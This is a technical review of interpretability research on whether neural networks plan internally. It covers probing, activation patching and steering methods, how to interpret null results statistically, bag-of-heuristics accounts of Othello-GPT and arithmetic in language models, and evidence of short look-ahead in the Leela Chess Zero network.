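# Null results and heuristic explanations in the search for internal planning in neural networks

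## Internal planning, its rival explanations, and what a null result can show

Internal planning is one possible account of how a trained neural network produces a sequence of outputs, such as the words of a poem or the moves of a chess game. A network plans internally if it represents a later output, and that representation causes both the later output and the steps leading to it. Any such plan would be in the numbers that the network computes on the way to its next output, not in the text or on the board. Interpretability research, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, looks for plans in those numbers.

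Some researchers have found such plans. In the best-known case, a team at the AI company Anthropic reported that its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku selects candidate rhyme words before writing the line that will end in one of them. Other researchers found no plan, found one that reached only a word or two ahead, or found that simple local rules explained the behaviour just as well. How far these negative results weaken the positive ones depends on what counts as planning and on whether the tests could have detected a plan.

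### What a transformer computes

Most of the networks in these studies are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation. Each token in the text becomes a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it twice. First, an attention block adds information from the vectors at this position and earlier ones, giving some positions more weight than others. A feedforward block (also called an MLP) then transforms the vector at its own position and adds the result. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and samples the next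 token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

The numbers computed along the way are the network's activations. Each block adds to the running vector instead of replacing it, so researchers think of that vector as a shared channel that every block reads from and writes to. They call it the residual stream, and *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes it as the main pathway that carries the model's internal representation across layers.

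Attention cannot read from later positions, so nothing computed at one word can depend on the words after it, but every later position can read what earlier positions computed. A model could therefore store a rhyme word in the residual stream at the end of one line and use it at each word of the next. The architecture allows this kind of planning but does not require it, and a model that works out each token from scratch, using the text so far, can also write a decent couplet.

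### Planning and its rivals

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning by two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that the model represents a token or concept, and this representation causes it to output that token or concept later than the next token. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation causes the model to first write a context that suits the token.

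Hanna and Ameisen's simplest example requires a model to prepare one word ahead. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that continues with "an" instead of "a" has apparently already arrived at "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, a family of open models, they found internal features representing "accountant" that raised the probability of "an". Switching those features off made the model worse at choosing "an".

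When completing "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent Austin as soon as it has processed "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would satisfy forward planning. But the model would have written "is" next whatever the capital was called, so the representation of Austin did not affect the word leading up to "Austin", and on this definition the model did not plan.

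Evidence of planning needs to be causal because a future token can be decodable from a model's present activations even if the model hasn't planned it. Earlier work often treated such decoding as sufficient evidence. Hanna and Ameisen give the counterexample of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Someone with access to its activations could probably predict many of its future tokens, because the present number determines all the later ones, but the model only needs to add two at each step. Plenty of ordinary text is predictable too, so future tokens can be decodable there for the same reason.

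The obvious rival to planning is improvisation, where the network chooses each output only when it is due. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, illustrate the difference with a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". An improvising model writes the second line word by word and looks for a rhyme for "grab it" only when it reaches the end. A planning model selects "rabbit" or "habit" before it begins the second line, then writes a line that can end with that word. Both processes may produce the same line, so the text alone can't show which one the model used.

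Improvisation refers to when a network makes a choice, while a heuristic is one way of making it. A heuristic is a simple local rule that is right often enough to be useful and does not represent the future. Many such rules can contribute to the same output without any general algorithm, which researchers call a bag of heuristics. The resulting behavior can look a lot like foresight.

Game-playing networks need two more terms. Look-ahead means using information about a specific future move to choose the present one, along a single line of play. Search means comparing several possible future lines before choosing. A network may do the first without the second, so evidence that a chess network represents its own next move but one is not yet evidence that it weighs alternatives. (Researchers have also reported planning in recurrent agents, which carry an internal state from step to step, trained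 on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.)

Researchers define planning differently. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) say forward planning requires only an early representation that encodes properties of a later goal, which can be a whole family of rhymes such as "-ight". They too require causal evidence of both forward and backward planning before they call planning successful, but they conclude that planning is universal across the 23 open models they tested, down to one billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen found forward but little backward planning when Qwen-3 models completed couplets. The two groups use different measures of whether the middle of a line prepares its end, so readers need to check which measure supports a claim that a model does or does not plan.

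### The instruments

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some fact from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is positive or which word will come five tokens later. If it does well on examples it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about that fact. A powerful probe may learn to work out the answer itself, so careful researchers also train it on randomized labels for comparison. Even with this control, high accuracy shows only a correlation and, as Ferrando and colleagues point out, gives no evidence that the model uses the information to make its predictions.

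Hanna and Ameisen encountered this limit. They asked models to continue a children's story with a sentence introducing a new animal, and trained probes on activations at the last token of the prompt to predict which of the four most common animals would appear. On Llama-3 8B, the probes reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then replaced every layer's activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. Every model they tested produced the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases.

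Activation patching overwrites a model's activations in one run with activations saved from another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher saves the activations from the Eiffel Tower run, runs the Colosseum prompt, and replaces the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was sufficient to carry the difference. If the answer doesn't change, researchers usually infer that the information is elsewhere.

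Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give two reasons to distrust that reading. First, the output may depend on components A and B together, in which case patching a working A into a run where B is still wrong does nothing, although A matters. Second, either component may be enough, in which case breaking A does nothing because B still works. Real transformers contain backups of this second kind, which become active when a researcher disables the main component. They typically recover only part of the lost effect, about 70% in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, so disabling the main component still changes the output, but by less. A network that stored its rhyme word at two positions could still produce the rhyme after losing either copy.

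Patching tests sufficiency when it goes from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not, and necessity when it goes the other way. In both cases, the result applies only to the prompts tested and the difference between them.

Ablation is a cruder method, in which the researcher sets activations to zero, or to their average over many inputs, and checks what the network can no longer do. A failure shows that something in those activations mattered, but that may be the plan or just the information that the text is in English. Zeroing can also push the network into a state it never enters in normal use.

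In steering, a researcher adds a chosen direction to a model's activations and observes how the output changes. Maar and colleagues average a model's activations over lines that rhyme with "pain", subtract the average over lines that rhyme with "sick", and add the difference at a single token. If the next line then changes both its rhyme and the words before the rhyme, activations at that token can control both. This does not show that the network normally uses that direction, because a strong enough intervention can change the output through a mechanism the network does not use on its own. For example, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), a study of four small open models, found that at the one position where steering worked, the features responsible were inactive in the undisturbed network. Failed steering is also ambiguous, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong direction,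 layer or strength. Jacopin's best strength ranged from 1 to 25 depending on the set-up.

Finding a good direction is the hard part, and transcoders can help. A transcoder is an auxiliary model that predicts a feedforward block's output from its input, using a very long list of features, nearly all of which are zero on any given text. This sparsity is meant to give each feature one readable meaning, such as "accountant" or "near the end of a line". A cross-layer transcoder does the same but writes to several later layers at once. Researchers can trace which features influence others, then switch features off to check those connections.

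However, they trace an imitation of the network. It always leaves some of the activation as reconstruction error, and the trace omits any concept for which the transcoder learned no feature. Hanna and Ameisen's tracing method also holds attention patterns fixed, so it misses any effect a feature has on where the model attends. They encountered the problem of missing features in sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the number after the verb determines whether the verb is "is" or "are". They found features for the number 1 more often than features for larger numbers, and could not tell whether the network lacked the others or the transcoder had missed them.

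### Four kinds of negative finding

Reports that a network does not plan, or does not plan much, rest on quite different evidence.

In the strict sense, a null result occurs when a test that could have detected a plan finds none. Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, which finished it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Nothing they examined inside the model both encoded "habit" in advance and shaped the words before it. The finding applies to that model and that couplet, and its strength as evidence against planning depends on how likely the method was to detect a plan.

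In other cases, researchers find planning, but only over short distances. Examples include Qwen-3 choosing "an" because it plans to write "accountant", and look-ahead in the chess network Leela. Such results are evidence against both the claim that networks never plan and claims of long-range planning. To show that the planning is limited to short distances, however, researchers must also test longer distances with a method that could detect planning there.

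Some rule-based accounts fit the evidence as well as planning does. The main examples come from work on Othello-GPT, a network trained on records of a board game, and on arithmetic in language models. If a collection of local rules predicts the same outputs and probe scores as planning, those results neither favour planning nor rule it out. Deciding between the two accounts requires a case in which their predictions differ.

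The remaining kind of null result involves no search inside the network. Researchers set a task that seems to need planning, and the network fails to learn it, as with the path-star graph, a small puzzle about picking the right branch at a fork. Such a failure is evidence about the training method and perhaps the architecture, but it is little evidence about what a model trained on other data does when it succeeds at a different task. One possible cause of the failure is teacher forcing, the practice of giving a model the correct earlier tokens during training in place of its own. Hanna and Ameisen, citing work by Bachmann and Nagarajan, note that a model trained this way is given the "an" before "accountant" whether or not it prepared for the noun.

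A failure also counts as evidence against planning only if the model has the other skills required for the task. Hanna and Ameisen found that the smaller Qwen-3 models could do the subtraction in the dog sentences they got wrong. The models produced the right number even after the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog", but did not use the answer in time to choose the verb.

### How much an empty result excludes

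Suppose a researcher intervenes on the activations that should hold a rhyme plan, lets the model write 20 lines, and finds that the rhyme moved in none of them. If the intervention really works at a rate p, and the lines are independent, the chance of no success in n lines is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

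For 20 lines that gives 13.9%. So 0 out of 20 leaves room for an effect in about one line in seven. With 300 lines and no success, the bound falls to 1.0%. (Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answers.)

Whether 14% is good enough depends on the claim being tested. Anthropic's researchers reported that planting a new rhyme word in Claude 3.5 Haiku changed the end of the line in 70% of poems. An effect that large would practically never produce 0 out of 20, but a model that responded in one line out of ten would produce that result 12% of the time. Twenty lines can therefore rule out planning as strong as Haiku's but can easily miss weaker or occasional planning.

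Real experiments are usually less sensitive than this, because they compare steered lines with unsteered ones and the unsteered rate is uncertain too. Jacopin began with 20 lines per condition and concluded that the design could not distinguish a near-zero baseline from a rate below 40%. Exact 95% intervals give the same figure, since the interval for 0 out of 20 extends to about 17% and 8 out of 20 is the smallest count whose interval starts above that. A later patching experiment in the same study used 1,260 lines per condition and could detect a rate of 1.4%.

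The formula also assumes independent trials. Three hundred lines sampled from one poem put a tight bound on the rate for that poem but hardly any bound on the rate for poems in general, because the general bound depends more on the number of different prompts than on the number of samples.

Testing more lines does not make up for a method that cannot detect a plan in the form it takes. If a method detects only a share s of the plans that exist, a null result bounds p multiplied by s, where p is the true rate of planning. With 300 trials and a method that detects one plan in ten, the true rate could still be about 10%. If the method detects none, the result puts no limit on the rate. Nobody knows s for a real network, though there are ways to learn something about it.

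A null result is more informative if the same method finds plans elsewhere. When Nainani and colleagues ran their procedure on Gemma-2-2B writing short programs, it flagged planning in some of them, so the null result on the couplet can't be explained by a method that never detects planning. The method may still miss plans for rhymes, because it assumes that a plan for a word will appear in features that directly make that word more likely. A plan held as a sound or a theme might not. They also exclude ambiguous cases from their counts, such as when steering reduces the output to nonsense, and label them "can't say".

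Another option is to drop the suspect assumption and test again. Jacopin's feature search could only find features that write a rhyme word, so it would have missed a plan in any other form. The later patching experiment did not rely on features. It replaced the whole residual stream at the line break, at every layer, with the one from a poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme still did not change detectably, so the limits of the feature search do not explain the null result at that position in Gemma 2 2B, the only model tested. The patching experiment would still have missed a plan stored at another token or in several places at once, so Jacopin describes the plan as "not recovered" rather than refuted.

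## Othello-GPT and arithmetic: many local rules instead of one algorithm

Listing the legal moves in a board game does not require planning, and neither does subtracting 68 from 226, because the input already determines the right answer and no later output has to shape an earlier one. The two tasks matter to the argument about planning because networks do them well and researchers can read from the activations the quantity that a sensible algorithm would compute. Several groups have examined how networks do these tasks, and much of what they could identify was a large collection of narrow rules. Good performance and a readable quantity are therefore not enough to show that a network runs such an algorithm.

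### A board in the activations

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A player may place a disc on an empty square only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A game lasts up to 60 moves, and a disc may change colour many times.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a GPT variant with eight layers and about 25 million parameters, to predict legal moves in Othello without telling it the rules or showing it a board. The standard version learned from 20 million games, each written as a list of squares. The players in those games chose randomly among legal moves, so the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability and every other move none. Training therefore did not reward the network for preferring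 good moves to bad ones.

Li and colleagues trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, got more than 20% of squares wrong, while probes with an extra layer got error rates as low as 1.7%. Nanda and colleagues then changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. With these labels, a linear probe passes 99% accuracy from the end of layer four onwards, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025). Editing the activations along the probe's directions also changes which moves the network predicts, so the network uses this representation of the board to make its predictions.

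Othello-GPT seems to have only one such board. Singh and colleagues trained a probe on the activations after layer 5, erased the directions it used, and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe scored 33%, the same as guessing among three labels. This removes the worry that a backup copy might hide the effect of an intervention, at least for linear copies at this layer.

A network can represent the board accurately and still compute it using shortcuts. The probes don't show how Othello-GPT turns the list of moves into a board, or the board into a set of legal moves. Many people took the board representation as proof of a world model. In the post *Actually Othello GPT has a linear emergent world*, Neel Nanda welcomed clearer evidence of "fully-fledged world models". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses Othello-GPT as a positive example of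 an internal model, and contrasts this with exploiting superficial statistics.

### One rule, followed through a game

In a 2024 interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues concluded that the network probably computes the board state with many independent decision rules, each covering only a small part of the board.

A companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces one of these rules. In its notation, letters name rows, so A4, B4, C4 and D4 run inward from the edge of the board. At move 5 of the first test game (counting from zero), a player has just taken A4. After layer 0, the network's first layer, the probe rates C4 about equally likely to be "mine" or "theirs". After layer 1, it correctly classifies C4 as "theirs".

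Most of that change comes from the feedforward block in layer 1, and much of it from a single neuron, number 421. Each neuron in such a block responds to some pattern in the residual stream and, when active, adds a fixed vector to the stream. Neuron 421's vector pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". Its activation comes largely from the information that A4 was the latest move, some of which passes through a neuron in layer 0. The note attributes about 37% of the change at C4 to neuron 421, and about 60% of that neuron's activation to the move on A4, so the rule accounts for 20 to 25% of the change at C4.

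The rule "A4 was just played, so the squares below it are theirs" is not always true in Othello. A disc played on A4 may flip discs along row A or a diagonal and none in column 4. In 13 of the 50 test games, at least one of B4 and C4 was not "theirs" after a player took A4. In six of those games, one of the two squares was empty and neuron 421 did not fire. In the other seven, one or both squares were "mine", but the neuron fired anyway and pushed the model's internal board toward the wrong state. Later layers corrected the error, by layer 3 or 4 in six of the seven games.

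Game 11 shows how the network handles an empty square. At move 28, a player takes A4 while B4 is still empty. A second neuron in layer 0, number 377, is active and suppresses neuron 421. In games where someone has already played on B4, three attention heads carry a signal from that earlier move that keeps neuron 377 off. The full rule is therefore "if A4 was just played, and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards 'theirs'". The note explains how the network checks B4 but not how it checks C4.

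This single rule covers one line of squares and explains less than a quarter of one change. Lin and colleagues acknowledge in the note that extending the explanation to the whole board is a conjecture. They support it by showing that, across many games, the probe's reading for a square often rises and falls from layer to layer before it settles, as it would if many fallible rules were adding to and correcting one another.

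Their evidence on the second step, from board to legal moves, is broader. They counted 1,036 board patterns that make some move legal, such as an empty square followed by two opposing discs and then one of the player's own. They treated each neuron as a yes-or-no detector and checked, over 60,000 positions, whether it was active exactly when one of a group of patterns was present. The match had an F1 score above 0.99 for 610 neurons. Among these, the neurons in layers 4 to 6 whose patterns all make the same move legal covered 75.2% of all patterns. Lowering the F1 cut-off to 0.9 raised the coverage to 90.6%.

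Lin and colleagues then switched the detectors off. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the associated move by an average of 1.5% and changed that of other squares by 0.03%. In the final layer it raised the move's probability by 15%, so the neurons there suppress moves, perhaps to even out the probabilities of the legal ones. The effects are concentrated on the expected square, but 1.5% is small. An effect of that size would be expected if many neurons contribute to every move, but also if these neurons were a minor part of an undiscovered mechanism. Lin and colleagues say they cannot rule out a single succinct algorithm alongside the rules. They also suspect that Othello-GPT is much too large for its task, and that a smaller network might have to learn something more compact.

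Rules that are probably right, with later layers to correct them, may be close to the best this architecture can do, which is another reason not to read them as a failure to find the "real" algorithm. The obvious program replays the game one move at a time, which takes up to 60 sequential steps, but the network has only eight layers. It also can't pass a finished board from one move to the next. If the board at move 19 is complete only after layer 5, the computation for move 20 can't read it before layer 6, when its own board should already be finished. Commenters on the interim report pointed out that whatever the network takes from earlier moves must therefore be half-finished.

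### Whether single neurons carry the rules

In the post *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), Jim Maar tested a stricter version of the claim. He had seen neurons that appeared to flip particular discs, so he wrote a set of rules to describe them. Each rule specified a disc that closes a line, the direction of the line, and the number of discs to flip. He matched neurons to rules by their average activity over 10,000 games. Then, for each move, he worked out which rules applied, kept the neurons that matched them, and set all other feedforward neurons to their average activity. If single neurons implement the rules, the right discs should still flip on the model's internal board.

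Keeping only these neurons worked no better than averaging out every neuron, except in the later layers, where the test left many neurons untouched. Maar calls this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons perform interpretable rules, but adds that he tried only one specific set of rules, checked only one example thoroughly and may have had a bug in his code. The test is also harsh because it requires a handful of neurons to do the job alone, whereas the rules in the interim report work by combining and correcting one another.

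Maar also found that most attention heads in Othello-GPT attend either to the current player's past moves or to the opponent's, in proportions that vary little between games and shrink with distance. Maar's post proposes that the heads copy each disc's colour from earlier moves and give extra weight to moves at which the disc flipped, so that the network takes something like a weighted average of the disc's recent colours. This approximation agreed with the real attention layers on 81.8% of occupied squares, and on up to 97% for some combinations of layer, move and square. The approximation applies one procedure across the whole board, with different heads covering different regions, so it looks more like a general method than anything in the interim report.

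Singh and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the interim report, automated the search for rule-like neurons. For each neuron they trained a small decision tree, a chain of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move, to predict the neuron's activity. In layer 5 the trees predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons well (R² above 0.7, where 1 is perfect). The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with the trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

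Singh and colleagues also tested whether the rules were specific. A move may be legal because of a diagonal line in one position and because of a row in another. They switched off the neurons that, according to their trees, respond to one of these patterns. Over the 48 squares outside the centre, the move lost more than 99% of its probability in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made it legal, and in 0.76% of the positions where the other pattern did. This tenfold difference is good evidence that the neurons do what their trees describe. But in about two thirds of the targeted positions the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, and Singh and colleagues infer that their analysis misses other mechanisms. Their method suits neurons that follow short rules, and they say it cannot capture Maar's colour-copying circuit.

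The evidence supports the bag-of-heuristics account well for about half of one layer and for the last step of the computation. The account of how the network builds its representation of the board rests on a few traced examples and one failed generalisation.

Other work tests Othello-GPT's grasp of the game without examining its neurons. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a result by Vafa and colleagues on a version trained on real championship games. That version may predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. If even a small fraction of its moves are replaced with other legal ones, most of its games become invalid. The version trained on random games does not have these faults. From this contrast, Cao and colleagues conclude that a network can predict legal moves almost perfectly, and have a board state that can be decoded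 almost perfectly, while probably memorising statistics of its training sequences.

Even the random-games version is less exact than its accuracy suggests. Its top choice was illegal only 0.007% of the time in Maar's test, but Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves grows over the game and reaches 7.1% by move 58.

One paper, *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* by Du, Hong and colleagues, decodes a feature called tile stability from Othello-GPT and connects it to long-term planning. A disc is stable if no later move can flip it, so the feature concerns the future. However, the present board determines which discs are stable, so a network that tracks the board could make stability decodable without considering any later moves. The sequence 0, 2, 4, 6 presents the same problem.

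### Subtraction by accumulation

Arithmetic has general algorithms that are taught in school, so it is easier than for Othello to say what a network would compute if it used one. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for such an algorithm in Llama3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, four language models without special training in arithmetic. Each prompt consisted of a number, an operator, a second number and an equals sign. The numbers were small enough to be single tokens, so the model had to produce the whole answer in one step.

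To find the components responsible, they patched activations between unrelated problems. The model processes "226 − 68 =", whose answer r is 158, but one component's activation comes from a run on "21 + 17 =", whose answer r′ is 38. If P is a probability before the patch and P* the same probability after it, the component's effect is

E = ½ × [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r) ]

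The first term grows when the patch makes 38 more likely, and the second grows when it makes 158 less likely. Averaging E over many prompts gives a ranking of the components by importance.

In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the final position. The feedforward blocks there, from layer 16 on, then produce the answer. The researchers set everything outside this circuit to its average activation, and the circuit alone preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. Within the blocks, about 200 neurons per layer were enough, or roughly 1.5% of them. (All these prompts were ones that the model answers correctly, so the circuit describes its successes.)

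Most of the 200 neurons had recognisable activation patterns. Some are active when an operand or the result falls in a certain range, others when an operand or the result leaves a certain remainder on division or has digits that fit a template, and a few when the two operands are equal. Nikankin and colleagues call a neuron a direct heuristic if it responds to both operands and raises the scores of matching answers. An indirect heuristic responds to one operand, for example when the first number is even, and passes that information to later layers.

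For 226 − 68, one neuron in layer 24 is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third does the same for numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two neurons both raise the scores of 158, 168 and 178. Of these three numbers, the third neuron raises the score of only 158, so 158 gets the highest score. None of the three neurons computes the subtraction, and removing any one of them might not change the answer.

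The ablations fit this explanation. When the researchers switched off all neurons of one type, accuracy on problems to which the rule applies fell by an average of 29% from a baseline of 95%, and it fell less on other problems. In a second experiment, they chose which neurons to remove by listing the rules that a problem's numbers satisfy, such as 226, 68 and 158 in 226 − 68 = 158. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply. The paper's best evidence is that the researchers could predict which neurons a problem depends on from its numbers alone.

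The method assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule, but it accepted a match when the overlap between the neuron's pattern and the rule exceeded 0.6, so many of these rules may be loose descriptions. The account also explains the model's errors only weakly. Nikankin and colleagues expected failed problems to have fewer applicable rules, but found that on average they had more. Failed problems differed from successful ones in the rules' total contribution to the right answer, which was only slightly lower.

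They also checked whether the rules had replaced an earlier method. Pythia-6.9B has public checkpoints from its training, and the first that does arithmetic well is from step 23,000 of 143,000. The final set of rules builds up gradually from there. At each checkpoint, the heuristic neurons that remain at the end of training account for an average of 79% of what all heuristic neurons contribute. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so if the model used another mechanism during this period, that mechanism could not do the arithmetic alone.

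Rules like these can work across different forms of a question. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared symbolic problems, Python code and word problems in three Llama-3 models, and found that a compact set of neurons serves all three formats. They then took problems that a model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

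These neurons write the answer, and the successful run had the same operands, so the transfer may have just carried over the finished answer. The result is therefore better evidence that both formats end in the same neurons than evidence about why the second run failed. Still, the rules clearly apply to more than one way of writing a sum, so a bag of heuristics can generalise quite far without containing an algorithm.

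### Adding on a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B as well, along with Llama3.1-8B, and concluded that these models do use an algorithm to add. They start from how the models represent numbers. The activation for a number a is close to a fixed matrix C times the list

B(a) = [ a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), … ], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

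One entry grows linearly with the number. The others form pairs, and each pair goes round a circle once every time the number increases by T, with a different T for each pair. On the circle with T = 10, all numbers ending in 7 share a point. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a generalised helix.

Numbers can then be added by rotation. Adding 27 and 35 turns the T = 10 circle by seven tenths of a full turn and then by five tenths. It stops at two tenths, so the answer ends in 2. The T = 100 circle turns by 0.27 and then by 0.35 and stops at 0.62, so the last two digits are 62. The steadily growing entry can be used to distinguish 62 from 162. Earlier researchers had found this procedure, the "Clock" algorithm, in tiny networks trained on modular addition.

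Causal tests support the helix. In GPT-J, patching the true activation of the first operand into a run with a different first operand raised the score of the correct sum by up to 8.34. Patching in only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a general-purpose statistical compression and 3.09 for a polynomial. At the final position, a helix for a + b also describes the activations well. Layers 14 to 18 appear to build this sum helix, and layers 19 to 27 appear to turn it into an answer.

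However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the computation that combines the two operand helices into the helix of their sum, which is the step that would make the procedure an algorithm. They suspect it uses the trigonometric identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. They also acknowledge that the Clock may be one method in an ensemble. The helix does worse than the statistical compression on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0.

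The two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. A neuron that favours sums ending in 8 can be described as following a remainder rule or as reading the T = 10 circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to complete 80% of prompts, which is similar to the sparsity that Nikankin and colleagues found. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of these neurons with fitted functions of the same four periods, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. The heuristic neurons in GPT-J therefore seem to take their inputs largely from the helix.

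Researchers still disagree about whether one operation generates all the rules or training assembled them one by one. A shared number representation is compatible with both views. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as part of a more complex mechanism, and theirs is the safer general description because it covers four operators, while the Clock covers only one. Naganna and colleagues also list a mixed account, in which a rough estimate of size runs in parallel with an exact treatment of digits. These accounts all concern models that treat a whole number as one token. A model that receives separate digits could work column by column, and both groups expect that it might use a different method.

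### Whether chained rules can amount to search

A network made of simple local rules is not necessarily simple as a whole. A processor running a chess program performs a long series of local checks, and anyone who looked only at those checks would have trouble finding the program. A commenter on the interim report gave the example of a textbook circuit that adds numbers in a fixed number of steps. It uses only simple logical operations, and the algorithm isn't visible in any one of them. A long enough chain of local rules could also carry out search.

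This is right in principle, so finding heuristics in a network doesn't show that it does no search. All 1,036 Othello patterns are instances of a single rule of the game, that a move must trap a line of the opponent's pieces, applied to each square and direction. A network that checks all of them at once might be running one algorithm in parallel.

Some of what Othello-GPT does may be an unrolled algorithm, but neuron 421 does not fit that description. It marks three squares as the opponent's because of a move on A4, and gets this wrong in seven games out of 50. A correct algorithm, however it is laid out, has no step that produces a guess that is corrected later.

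Search also requires comparing several possible futures. The rules that researchers have identified in Othello-GPT take the present board and past moves as input, and none takes the board that would exist after a candidate move. Othello-GPT does apply rules in sequence and processes all the empty squares together, which looks a little like listing options, but training doesn't teach it to prefer one legal move over another, since it rewards equal probabilities for all of them. In the subtraction example, 158, 168 and 178 are competing answers to the present question, not possible futures.

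The network's depth would also limit any search. Each imagined move would use some of the eight layers, so a search within a single pass would have to be short.

If a chain of local rules represented a future position, and changing that representation changed the present move, the network would be looking ahead, however simple its neurons. Training on random Othello games does not encourage look-ahead, let alone search, but training on chess games between strong players does encourage look-ahead. The evidence from the chess network Leela is correspondingly harder to explain with local rules alone.

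## Leela Chess Zero: look-ahead that is short and depends on the position

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine in which a neural network suggests moves to a search program. The network plays well even without the search program, and researchers have found that it uses information about its own future moves to choose its current one. The evidence is strong for its next turn, varies with the position for the turn after that, and is barely detectable for the third. Almost all of this evidence comes from hard puzzles, and a network that had only learned many tactical patterns would also produce some of it.

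### The network without its search

For each position, Leela's network produces a policy, which gives every legal move a probability, and a value, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Leela's developers wrote a search program that looks ahead by following promising moves into future positions and running the network on each one. The program then plays the move it has examined most often. To find out whether the network itself had learned to look ahead, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy alone, which the network computes in a single pass.

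The network is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and about 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and every square can attend to every other. A move's final score depends only on the vectors at the squares the piece leaves and lands on. Researchers can therefore guess where the network stores information about a future move, which is much harder in a language model.

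A bot that used only the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, clearly below those of the best human players but far above those of most amateurs.

Leela's training encourages look-ahead more directly than training it to copy good players would. Its developers trained this version on the results of searches by an earlier Leela network, so it had to predict the result of a search in one pass. Working out some of the consequences of moves internally would help, but so would learning enough patterns.

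The network also starts afresh at every position. It may represent the move it will play next turn, but those activations are gone by the time the turn comes, so they can't cause the later move. At most, then, Leela can show the backward half of planning. (The original network receives the preceding board positions as input, though not its own earlier activations. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to do without even those, because invented boards have no history.)

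### Evidence from the third move

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black must capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. The principal variation is the best sequence of moves for both sides.

They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a principal variation of at least three moves. They kept those that Leela solved but that were difficult for a weak chess network with only 390,000 parameters. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious to the weak network, since the third move is hard to predict if the reply is uncertain. About 22,500 puzzles remained. They report that the weak network gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10% and the reply at least 50%, but later papers that reuse the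 dataset give these thresholds as 5% and 70%.

Activation patching required a second board that differed from the puzzle in a small but decisive way. The researchers generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept candidates that pushed Leela's probability for the winning move below 10% but hardly changed the weak network's probability for it. From these, they chose the board that changed the weak network's overall move probabilities least. The change should then have little effect on simple heuristics but affect any computation that works through the consequences of moves.

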